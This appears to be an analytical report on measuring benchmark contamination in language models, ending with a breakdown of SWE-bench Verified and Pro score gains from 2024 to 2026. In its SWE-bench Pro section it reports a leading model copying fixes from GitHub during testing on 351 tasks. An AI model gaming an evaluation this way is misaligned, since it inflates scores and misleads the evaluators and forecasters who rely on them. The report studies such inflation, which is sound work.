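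The amount contamination adds to a gain equals the change in the product of exposure and inflation. Suppose exposure rises from 10% to 30% between two models while inflation falls from 40 points to 20. The older model's score is 4 points too high and the newer one's is 6 points too high, so contamination explains only 2 points of the rise. Under Kitagawa's formula, wider exposure contributes +6 points and weaker inflation contributes −4.

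Outside controlled experiments, exposure is usually unknown because few developers publish their training data. It also depends on what counts as a leak. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and new items from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. A developer can remove every exact copy and still train on many items of the other two kinds.

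Outsiders can look for signs of memorisation, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. A common method is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it can complete the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) did this with MATH-500, a set of competition problems, showing models the first 60% of each problem's text. The test flagged 22.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The share was 31.5% when at most eight words were missing and 5.5% when at least 25 were, so many of the flags may come from endings that are easy to guess. Counting only word-for-word completions reduced the total to 8.8%, which shows that estimates of exposure for the same model and benchmark can differ by a factor of 2.6.

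Knowing how much of a benchmark leaked into a model's training data does not tell us how much the leak raised its score. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured this effect by choosing at random which items to leak. Each of 2,048 programming tasks offered four answers, and the correct one depended on a private fact that could not be worked out from the task. Singh fine-tuned (trained further) two copies of a model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their success on the same tasks. Across two models and two programming languages, exposure raised success by between 3.2 and 10.7 points, although the number of training examples was the same each time. The sampling settings and the strength of the fine-tuning varied, which may explain part of the difference. Because the tasks were unsolvable without the leak, the experiment also does not show how much a leak helps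 with items that a model has some chance of solving.

Inflation also depends on how often the model sees a test item in training and what else it is trained on. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to scores, while about 100 copies raised them close to the maximum. Adding fresh training data and sampling answers more randomly both weakened the effect. These models had at most 344 million parameters, so the number of copies needed may be very different for a frontier model.

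*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. Its average score was 10.8 points higher than after training on 15,000 clean examples. The difference varied by benchmark, even though every item had leaked. The score on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 40.0% instead of 21.7%, while the score on another competition, AMC 2023, was the same. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced 60.0% on AIME 2025, so a large gain on a public benchmark can occur without a leak.

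### Searching the training data

When the training data are public, researchers can search them for test items and compare the model's success rate on items with and without a match. The difference is a first estimate of how much contamination inflates the success rate on matched items. Multiplying it by the share of items that have a match gives an estimate of the effect on the overall score.

Matched items may be easier to begin with. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and so probably appear online more often. It proposes measuring difficulty with a panel of models that cannot have seen the benchmark, then comparing items that were likely seen with unseen items of equal difficulty. It also warns that using the same results both to identify the likely seen items and to measure success on them would make scores look inflated even if nothing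 had leaked. This is the same regression to the mean that affects sorting items by an older model's results.

Searches for contamination can also miss reworded test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, surveyed the filters that developers of prominent models say they use. Every method the developers specified looks for matching text, typically a run of 10 to 20 identical words or word fragments. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions a filter for meaning but does not explain it. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several such filters to items with the same content in different words, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

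Even a large leak may add little to a score. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark in the data used for the last training stage of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. (The developers have since corrected this.) The model scored 28.4% before that stage and 32.9% after it. Unless the rest of that stage made the model worse at these puzzles, the leak added at most 4.5 points.

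### Rewriting the items

Another way to estimate inflation is to change the items and test the same model again. If the model memorised the original text, its score should fall. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with their contaminated models, changing the wording of some problems and the numbers in others. Both changes lowered the success rate to that of the uncontaminated models, which was practically zero, so the drop measured the whole effect of the contamination.

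Rewriting the tasks does not expose every kind of leak. In Singh's experiment, the leak's effect was between 3.2 and 10.3 points after the tasks were paraphrased, almost the same as before, because the leaked fact still determined the answer. A drop in score after rewriting therefore measures only the inflation that depends on the original wording or numbers. It can also overstate that inflation if the new version is harder, for example because it contains larger numbers.

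*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, 2026) uses rewriting differently, to audit how sensitive scores are to possible contamination. In the baseline, one copy of a model reads a question and passes it on as fully as it can to a second copy, which answers without seeing the original. In the noisy version, between one and nine copies each delete part of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant material, and the answering copy receives all their texts together. Song and colleagues argue that without contamination, the noisy version should not consistently beat the baseline. If it does, the fragments may have helped the model recall the test.

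The audit tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. Five models beat the baseline with one noisy copy, and 10 did with eight copies. Across all the models, one noisy copy corrected 112 wrong answers but made 150 right answers wrong, a net loss of about 3 percentage points. Nine copies corrected 180 and made 116 wrong, a net gain of about 5 points.

Memory is only one possible explanation for the noisy version's lead. Nine incomplete versions of a question may together contain everything in the original, and a capable model may add useful hints when it rewrites a problem. Either would help even on questions that no model has seen, so running the same audit on fresh questions would show how much of the gain comes from pooling the texts. Even then, the audit could only identify suspicious scores, because the size of the noisy version's lead doesn't measure how many points too high the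 original score is.

### Fresh items of the same kind

A more direct comparison uses new items that resemble the public ones but no model can have seen. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known early example, GSM1k, which was built to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

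Human writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks, and the team kept 1,205 whose answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The team also checked that the two sets were equally difficult. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. But these models are much weaker than the ones whose scores are in doubt, so their results can't show whether the sets are equally hard for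 strong models.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families had a gap at nearly every size. Frontier models had little or no gap. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with a gap of 6 points, still solved more than half of GSM1k's new problems, so it had not simply memorised answers.

Leaked text explained only part of the gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, with clear exceptions. One of the models with the largest gaps showed little sign of training on the text, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that it learned from synthetic data about the solutions. Another model family had some GSM8K problems in its public training data but no meaningful gap. A gap between public and fresh items thus measures how much a model's success depends on the public set, whether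 or not leaked text is the cause.

### Before and after release

Writing new test items is expensive, so researchers often use items published after a model's training data ended. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model whose training data ended in July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of those from 2025, a drop of 21.8 points.

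The whole drop can't be attributed to contamination. The model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones, but when it finished, it was right 90.3% of the time on the older problems and every time on the new ones. This suggests that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar. The paper finds a likely sign of memorization only among unfinished attempts, where the model still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older problems and none of the new ones. Because 38% of the older problems were left unfinished, those answers account for about 2.5 (0.38 × 6.6) of the 21.8 points. With only 30 new problems, the 95% interval around the 2025 score is roughly ±17 points.

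A recent date doesn't guarantee that an item is new. *How Much Is Left Matters* mentions that the evaluation project MathArena found similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems that had been online before the contest. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites MathArena's evidence of contamination in AIME 2024 as a reason for also testing on a newer competition. Items that stay private, such as some of METR's tasks, are safer.

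### A difference-in-differences example

Comparing one model's scores on public and fresh items mixes up inflation and difficulty. Comparing two models on both sets removes any difference in difficulty that affects them equally. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. In this invented example, neither model can have seen the fresh items:

| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
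| Public items | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Matched fresh items | 55 | 68 | 13 |
| Gap between the sets | 5 | 12 | 7 |

The newer model gained 13 points on items that could not have leaked. If it had gained as much on the public items, it would have scored 73 on them, so 7 of the 20 points it gained there are inflation. This estimate holds whether the older model's 5-point gap between public and fresh items arose because the fresh items are harder or because the older model also benefited from a leak. If it did benefit from a leak, the newer model's total inflation is more than 7 points, but inflation still accounts for 7 points of the gain.

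The calculation assumes that the difficulty gap between the two sets would have stayed constant without additional contamination. If some other weakness on the fresh items would have widened the newer model's gap from 5 points to 8, only 4 points would be inflation. The assumption is hard to test because it concerns how strong models would perform without contamination, and most of them may have seen the public items.

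We also have to choose the scale on which the gap stays constant. On the logit scale, the fresh score rises from 0.20 to 0.75, a gain of 0.55. Adding this to the older model's public score of 0.41 gives 0.96, which corresponds to 72.3%. Inflation is then 80 − 72.3, about 7.7 points.

The choice of scale matters much more near the ceiling. If a model's public score rises from 85 to 97 and its fresh score from 75 to 91, the calculation in points gives −4 points of inflation, which would mean that contamination reduced the gain. Doing the calculation in logits and converting back to points gives +2. The results differ because the public items had less room for improvement, so the same gain in skill adds fewer points there. Logits are usually the better choice when the two sets start from different levels, but reporting both results shows how much the answer depends on the scale.

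The estimate combines four scores, so its sampling error is large. With 500 items in each set and one attempt per item, the 95% interval is about ±8 points if we treat the scores as independent. With 1,205 items in each set, the size of GSM1k, it is about ±5 points. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower, because two models tend to solve many of the same items. Even so, a few dozen fresh items are too few to detect inflation of 7 points.

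### Soft contamination in Olmo 3

The example treats every gain on fresh items as free of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on reworded test items can also improve results on items that did not leak. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second.

They first searched for such duplicates in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings were close together. For each test item, a language model then judged up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets, and a stronger model checked the matches it accepted. The search found duplicates for 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 100%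 of those in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises.

These figures use a broad definition of a duplicate. Among the CodeForces duplicates, 63% had a different problem statement and shared only the algorithm, compared with 43% for MBPP. Verbatim restatements made up 15% of the CodeForces duplicates and 2% of the MBPP ones. One MBPP exercise asks for the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a single line of code containing the formula, which any large collection of code would very likely include.

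When checked against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, almost every item would have at least one false match after 100 comparisons, so the figure of 100% depends on the stronger model's second check. But about 40% of the closest matches for MBPP counted as duplicates, far too many for such errors to explain. The search also missed some real duplicates and covered only a small part of the pretraining data, so Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds.

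Next, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The results varied by benchmark:

- MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require reasoning: accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, whether the training used exact copies or semantic duplicates.
- ZebraLogic: exact copies added 11.5 points on the half used for training and 6.5 on the other. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and one version lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.
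- MBPP: exact copies added 16.6 points on the half used for training and 2.4 on the other. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 and 7.2.

Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates produced no such gains, so familiarity with the topic was not enough to produce them. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the training items, and part of the improvement on MuSR may have come from those solutions. When a weaker model wrote them, accuracy reached only about 82%.

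In a third experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues aimed for a realistic amount of contamination. The search had suggested that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given MBPP item, so they applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained only on clean examples.

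Calling this contamination "realistic" is debatable. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the benchmark's natural duplication rate there seems close to zero. The experiment also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so 5% of the fine-tuning set came from one benchmark. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the clean model got worse. The two Qwen models provide stronger evidence, since both already had a significant advantage after five passes.

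Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains mostly don't transfer to related tests, but their control tests are weak. The control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. A test that hard might not detect a real improvement in reasoning. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was a set of science questions. The one close match was HumanEval, which tests Python programming as MBPP does, and its score rose from 55% to 67% after training on MBPP duplicates. The experiments therefore show that gains spread within a benchmark, but not how far they spread beyond it.

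### What fresh items miss

The third experiment can be used to check the difference-in-differences method, because the true effect of the contamination is known. The 125 duplicated mysteries stand in for public items and the other 125 for fresh ones. The table, calculated from the published averages after ten passes, compares the actual inflation on the public items with the estimate the method would give.

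| Model and type of duplicate | Inflation on duplicated items | Gain on the other items | Method's estimate | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, reworded | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 | 33% |
| Qwen3, reworded | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5, reworded | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 25% |
| Olmo 3, exact | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 | 99% |
| Qwen3, exact | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 | 83% |
| Qwen3.5, exact | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 | 69% |

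The method detects most of the effect of exact copies but only a quarter to a third of the effect of reworded ones. It misses the rest because it subtracts the gain on fresh items as if contamination had not contributed to it, although here contamination caused that gain.

In the worked example, the narrow gain (improvement confined to this benchmark and very similar ones) is at least 7 points, because some of the 13 points gained on fresh items may be narrow too. If training on similar items added 5 of those 13, the narrow gain is 12 points and the broad gain is 8. GSM1k has the same limitation. Frontier models did as well on its new problems as on GSM8K's, which is evidence against memorisation but doesn't rule out heavy training on school mathematics problems in the same style.

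### A test on AIME 2025

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025. They used MATH-500 for comparison because it is older than every model they compared, whereas a leak of AIME 2025 should affect only models released after the competition in February 2025.

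They fitted this equation:

logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

A positive γ means newer models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores would predict. The method resembles difference-in-differences, but it estimates from the data how strongly one score rises with the other, whereas the earlier example assumed equal gains. Among 90 models whose MATH-500 scores fell in the range common to both groups, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear inflation but could not rule out a modest effect.

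The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimated shift, so the data are compatible with no inflation or with more than twice the estimate.

Other changes could have produced a positive γ without a leak. For example, newer models that reason at greater length might improve more on the hard AIME problems than on MATH-500. But training on competition problems in general could raise both scores without affecting γ. The comparison also leaves out newer models that score higher on MATH-500 than any older model, because it is limited to the range that older and newer models share.

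The test is therefore evidence against large inflation specific to AIME 2025, but it doesn't rule out a narrow gain that affects both mathematics tests. It also doesn't contradict Spiesberger and colleagues, who showed the effect duplicates can have in small models but not how large that effect has been in frontier models.

### Training on the test task

Some narrow gains involve no leaked items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of the evaluation during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training data or choosing the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. They don't consider this cheating, and they assume it is acceptable or at least unavoidable.

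Researchers compared 56 base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. For the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, mainly because the older models improved much more.

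Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models recreated leads of 9 and 22 points over the untouched versions. In the second, newer models had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag when scored on which answer they gave the highest probability as a continuation. They had a large lead when the same questions listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. Memorised items are an unlikely cause of that lead, because the questions were the same in both formats.

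However, models may learn more than a test format from 600,000 mathematics problems. If the older models got better at mathematics in general, equal scores after fine-tuning would mean that the newer models already had this skill, not that their lead was false. The comparison also holds training computation constant, so it leaves out gains from using more. And it requires fine-tuning every model on the same data, which outsiders generally can't do with closed models.

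Whether such gains count as progress depends on what the benchmark is used for. A gain of 19 points is real for someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems, however the developer achieved it, but it may mislead a forecaster who uses the benchmark as a sign of general ability. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their own work, that developers may simply aim to cover all common tasks in training. They reply that people should then say openly that the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar problems.

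### Reporting bounds

In the worked example, a range for contamination's share of the gain is more informative than the single figure of 35% (7 points out of 20). The single figure doesn't show the choice of scale, the sampling error or the possibility that the gain on fresh items is partly narrow.

Fresh items provide one end of the range. For the other, Spiesberger and colleagues' advice is useful: report a related test from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Suppose the older model scored about 60 on such a test and the newer one scores 66. If a broad improvement would raise both tests equally, the related test suggests that 6 of the original 20 points are broad. The gain then divides as follows, before sampling error:

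| Part of the 20-point gain | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation specific to the public items | 7.0, from the gap in points | 7.7, from the gap in logits |
| All narrow gain, including that inflation | 7, if the whole gain on fresh items is broad | 14, if only the gain on the related test is broad |
| Broad gain | 6, from the related test | 13, from the fresh items |

The estimate from the related test is less reliable than the one from fresh items. The related test will understate the broad gain if it is too hard for both models, as TrueDetective was for Olmo 3. It will overstate the gain if narrow training also helps on it, as training on MBPP duplicates did on HumanEval. Without a suitable related test, the broad gain could be anywhere from 0 to 13 points, assuming contamination did not lower either score.

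A search of the training data usually reveals only a minimum for exposure, so it can't replace the upper estimate of narrow gain. Writing more fresh items reduces sampling error but doesn't shrink the gap between 7 and 14. To shrink that gap, evaluators need better related tests, preferably several in different formats, with scores for both the old and new models.

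## SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026, taken apart

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, rose from 33% to 96% in two years. Several teams have checked its tasks or solutions one by one, so it is a good case for seeing how far an actual score gain can be broken down into its causes.

Each of the 500 tasks starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that programmers on one of 12 open-source Python projects later resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Because the programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, a different but equally good fix can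 fail them.

OpenAI tried to reduce that problem when it built Verified from SWE-bench, a larger set released in 2023. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4o with the best open-source agent software of the time solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. The change of tasks had doubled the same model's score before the series began.

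| Month | Best score | Rise since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | 41.7 points |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | 6.0 points |
| April 2026 | 93.9% | 13.0 points |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | 1.6 points |
| July 2026 | 96.0% | 0.5 points |

The second and third scores come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which the company announced it had stopped reporting the benchmark. The last three come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports developers publish about new models) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. In September, Anthropic left Verified out of its results for Claude Fable 5.1.

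### A ceiling at 83.6%

By February 2026, progress had slowed to six points in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It audited the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

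In about 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In about 26 others, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't ask for. One mathematics task came from a fix for three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the model was given the description of only one. The remaining seven had various other faults.

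The ceiling follows from these figures:

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 faulty tasks

82 / 500 = 16.4%

100% − 16.4% = 83.6%

Mythos Preview scored ten points above 83.6%, the highest score possible if no model could honestly pass a faulty task. In February, less than two months earlier, the best score was 2.7 points below that limit, so the benchmark seemed to have little room left for improvement.

A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had built a method for converting Verified scores into time horizons but never published it, because the benchmark seemed to saturate at an unknown level well below 100%. The increase from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% to Mythos Preview's 93.9%, if taken at face value, would raise the 50% time horizon from 6 hours to about 34.

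Opus 5's score of 96.0% corresponds to 480 tasks. Only 418 tasks lie outside the faulty group, so it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI had already found that the faults didn't always prevent a pass, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, a model that passed them but no other faulty tasks would need to solve 369 of the other 418 to score 80%. It would still have 49 tasks without known faults left to solve, so the ceiling can't fully explain the slowdown.

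### Three ways past the ceiling

A model may pass a faulty task without any leak. OpenAI described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible. A capable programmer might guess the name `get_annotation` from the surrounding code, or fix two related bugs that the description leaves out. OpenAI's reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

Leaked fixes are another explanation. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers for up to 15 turns about each task, and all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identifier. GPT-5.2 showed a less direct leak in its written reasoning on one task, where it recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced `edit_only`, a parameter the tests require. These examples show that the models had seen some of the material,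 but OpenAI gave no figure for how many tasks were affected or how many points the leaks added.

Third, someone may have repaired the tests or dropped the worst tasks. This probably matters little for the scores in the table, since Anthropic says its runs covered all 500 tasks and mentions no repairs. It does matter when scores come from different evaluators. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses only the 484 tasks that work on its own systems. If the 16 missing tasks were all faulty, the ceiling would rise from 83.6% to 86.4%. Epoch AI also released a major upgrade to its agent software in February 2026, so its scores before and after that date are not directly comparable.

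The public evidence is much weaker on whether models guessed the missing requirements or remembered them. For its April system card, Anthropic used a Claude model to compare each solution with the original fix and estimate the probability that the solution was memorised. It then removed every task on which any attempt by any model looked suspicious. The main setting removed between 8% and 15% of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

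On Verified, that lead was 13.1 points, or about 65 tasks. By a rough calculation from these figures, the removed tasks account for at most about 25 of the 65, so copying that the filter could detect doesn't explain most of the lead. Mythos Preview may also have solved some of those 25 without copying.

Such a filter can miss subtler memorisation. Every solution that passes the `get_annotation` tests must contain that name, whether the model guessed or remembered it, so similarity to the original fix can't show which happened. Anthropic acknowledges that its results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks. Results for each of the 82 faulty tasks would show which ones the newer models pass, but not why. To find out why, evaluators would need new tasks with the same kinds of fault, whose fixes no model could have seen.

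### Tests that accept wrong solutions

OpenAI's audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests can also be too lenient, which is more likely to show up in tasks that models pass. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, adding ones aimed at unchecked parts of the code and at plausible but wrong solutions. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

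Some of the rejected solutions may be correct, because additional tests can also require more than the description does. But even if all of them are wrong, they affect the trend less than the level. If a fifth of all passes were false in both 2024 and 2026, the scores and the gain would all shrink by a fifth. Nobody appears to have measured the share of false passes for GPT-4o in 2024 or for the models that score above 90%. If that share has grown, the true gain is even smaller.

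### The same models on other programming tests

If the recent gains on Verified came only from leaked fixes, the same models should have improved little on other tests. The best comparison would use SWE-bench-Live or SWE-rebench, which continually collect new issues, but neither appears in Anthropic's summary tables. The nearest substitute in those tables is DeepSWE, whose 113 tasks are written from scratch to avoid contamination.

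Anthropic (2026) published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and the one for Opus 5 on 24 July. The table shows how much the scores rose in those two months. The Verified score for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's June system card. SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor to Verified, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers nine programming languages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
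|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6 | 96.0 | 7.4 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2 | 79.2 | 10.0 | 0.53 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.4 | 89.5 | 5.1 | 0.45 |
| DeepSWE | 59.0 | 68.8 | 9.8 | 0.43 |

Opus 5 improved on every test. Verified's gain is unremarkable in percentage points, but in logits, which account for how close its scores are to 100%, it is at least twice as large as any other test's. If Verified had improved by as many logits as Pro or DeepSWE, Opus 5 would have scored 92% or 93% on it. By this estimate, about 3 to 4 points of Verified's 7.4-point gain are specific to that test.

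That estimate is uncertain because DeepSWE has only 113 tasks. The 95% interval around its gain could be as wide as ±12 points, almost enough to include a gain as large as Verified's in logits. Faulty tests may also lower the comparison scores. Anthropic reports that some of Fable 5.1's valid solutions failed DeepSWE's hidden tests because those tests often fit a single reference solution. As the model's developer, Anthropic has an interest in reporting such faults, but audits of Pro have found the same problem.

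Another test shows no excess on Verified. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 65.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on APEX-SWE, the company's programming test. The gap is 0.83 logits, about the same as the 0.89 between the two models on Verified. Each APEX-SWE score has a margin of error of about 6 points.

### SWE-bench Pro has faulty tests too

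When OpenAI abandoned Verified in February, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, created by Scale AI. Pro's public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and many of the tasks require changing several files. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorisation in Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the new audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by software engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions ask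 for one space but the hidden test expects two. OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but didn't recommend a specific replacement.

Other audits found fewer broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only tasks with published evidence of a fault, 113 in total (15%).

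The ceiling calculation fails for Pro as well. Some of the tasks that OpenAI counts as broken have tests that check too little, which makes them easier to pass. Excluding these, 23% to 25% of the tasks are broken, which implies a ceiling of 75% to 77%. The best score was already 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit, and Fable 5.1 reached 81.2% in September.

In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a repaired version from Scale AI and Reflection AI. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. In most of the repaired tasks the grading software was at fault, and in 119 the tests required something that the instructions did not state. The team corrected instructions but did not change tests to match them. For repairs that followed from the team's audits, a second engineer then had to solve the task from the new text alone.

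Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired version, compared with 79.2% on the original in July. The model was the same, so the 20.2-point gain did not come from greater skill. Discarding tasks can explain at most 11.0 points, because even if Opus 5 had failed all 89 discarded tasks, its old passes would make up only 90.2% of the remaining 642. The other 9.2 points or more must come from the repairs and changes in test conditions.

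The repairs may also have made some tasks too easy. Fifteen tasks received new wording or extra detail that didn't fix a fault, though these make up only 2.3% of the set. The original fixes are older than the models, so Dan and colleagues can't rule out memorisation.

Models with internet access can also look up a fix during the test. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 tasks, or 15.6 points on the original benchmark. The repaired version blocks such access, but it is unknown how much this copying raised the scores developers published for Verified.

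Pro also provides indirect evidence about how models pass Verified's faulty tasks. If Opus 5 solved nearly all the sound tasks on the original Pro, as its later score of 99.4% suggests, it passed only about 11% to 16% of the tasks with overly strict tests or misleading instructions, compared with at least 76% of the faulty tasks on Verified. Leaked fixes could explain the difference, since Verified's have circulated for longer and OpenAI found more signs of memorisation there. But experts had already screened Verified once, so its remaining faults may be milder and easier to overcome by guessing. Pro's faulty grading software may also have rejected solutions to tasks that OpenAI considered sound, in which case Opus 5 passed more of Pro's faulty tasks than estimated.

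### What can be divided

The score on Verified rose by 62.8 points, from GPT-4o's 33.2% to Opus 5's 96.0%. Opus 5 passed at least 398 of the tasks that OpenAI's audit did not find faulty, and GPT-4o passed at most 166 of them. These tasks therefore account for at least 46.4 points of the rise, or about three quarters. Leaks and lenient tests could have inflated the gain on these tasks too.

Faulty tasks account for a much larger share of the most recent gains. If February's best model passed 31 faulty tasks, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, Opus 5 passed between 31 and 51 more. Those extra passes account for 6.2 to 10.2 of the 15.1 points gained since February, or roughly 40% to 70%. Extrapolating from those five months would mean relying largely on tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to pass fairly.

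Better agent software also contributed an unknown amount. On the repaired version of Pro, Dan and colleagues ran three models with three sets of agent software. The choice of software changed the scores of the two stronger models by less than 2 points and the weakest model's by 7.5. The effect on GPT-4o could have been larger.

A model can pass a faulty task by remembering its fix, so the parts in the table overlap and don't add up to 62.8 points.

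| Part of the rise | What the evidence allows | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the set of tasks | Estimate | About zero, if every developer ran all 500 tasks |
| Tasks without a known fault | Lower bound | At least 46.4 points |
| Tasks with faulty tests | Upper bound | At most 16.4 points |
| Copied fixes that a filter can detect | Upper bound, for one step only | About 5 of the 13.1 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
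| Wrong solutions that pass | Estimate for the level, not the gain | About a fifth of the passes by the top 30 agents that Yu and colleagues checked |
| Fixes remembered without visible copying, or found online | Unknown | |
| Better agent software and larger computing budgets | Unknown | |

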